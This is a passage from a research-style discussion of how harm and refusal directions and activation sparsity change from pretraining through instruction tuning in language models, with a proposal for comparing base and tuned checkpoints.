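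The same problem affects density, so any gap in the base model has to be compared with the gap at step 0. This comparison is more sensitive when the familiar and unfamiliar prompts match in structure.

The directions changed in stages. The relations between categories of harm shifted sharply in about the first thousand steps and then stayed fairly stable, while the finer structure reorganised more, at some point between step 0 and step 100,000. The overall direction changed most between the base model and SFT, and that change largely persisted through DPO and the final stage. Average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts moved at the same times, so much of the change probably affected the whole representation and not just the concept of harm.

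Even so, the base model's directions had some use in the tuned model. Maruyama and Pace added directions from several checkpoints to the Instruct model's hidden states and measured how often it refused requests. Directions from the start of pretraining mostly produced incoherent text. Those from step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly but predictably, and directions from the tuned checkpoints had a much stronger effect. Pretraining apparently produced part of the structure that the tuned model uses, and fine-tuning made refusals far more sensitive to it. A density study should be able to detect this kind of mixed result.

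### Sparsity in matched pairs

The closest published comparison of sparsity in matched base and tuned models concerns feed-forward networks. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) measures how many activations can be set to zero before a model's performance suffers. The models tested include base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5.

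For each vector, they kept the largest entries until these made up a chosen share $p$ of the sum of absolute values, and set the rest to zero. With $p = 0.5$, this zeroes three of the four entries in (3, 1, 1, 1) but only two in (1, 1, 1, 1). They then lowered $p$ and recorded the *critical sparsity*, the highest share of zeros at which the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy on a set of standard tests.

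Critical sparsity generally increased with model size. It did not differ consistently between the base and tuned Qwen2.5 models, so instruction tuning does not seem to make feed-forward networks generally more or less tolerant of sparsity. This is only indirect evidence about density, because critical sparsity depends on how much later computation relies on small activations as well as on how many there are. Szatkowski and colleagues also averaged over whole tests and did not compare familiar with unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning could widen the gap between the two without changing the average tolerance.

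The missing measurement is simple and takes fairly little compute. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B is public, as are the models from each stage of the Tülu recipe. Running Jin and colleagues' prompts through all of them would show whether the gap in Top-k energy exists before fine-tuning and which stage changes it most. Qwen2.5 also has public base and instruction-tuned versions, so the same test could be run on a second model family. OLMo 2 is a better choice for following the full sequence from random weights through fine-tuning, provided the base model is the checkpoint that Ai2 fine-tuned.

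Researchers should run every prompt through both models with and without the chat template. With the template, the last token is usually a marker that a reply should begin, and the tuned model has been trained far more to predict what follows it. If the base model shows the gap on plain text but not with the template, the unfamiliar format may be hiding a pattern that pretraining produced. If only the tuned model shows the gap, in both formats, fine-tuning is the more likely source.
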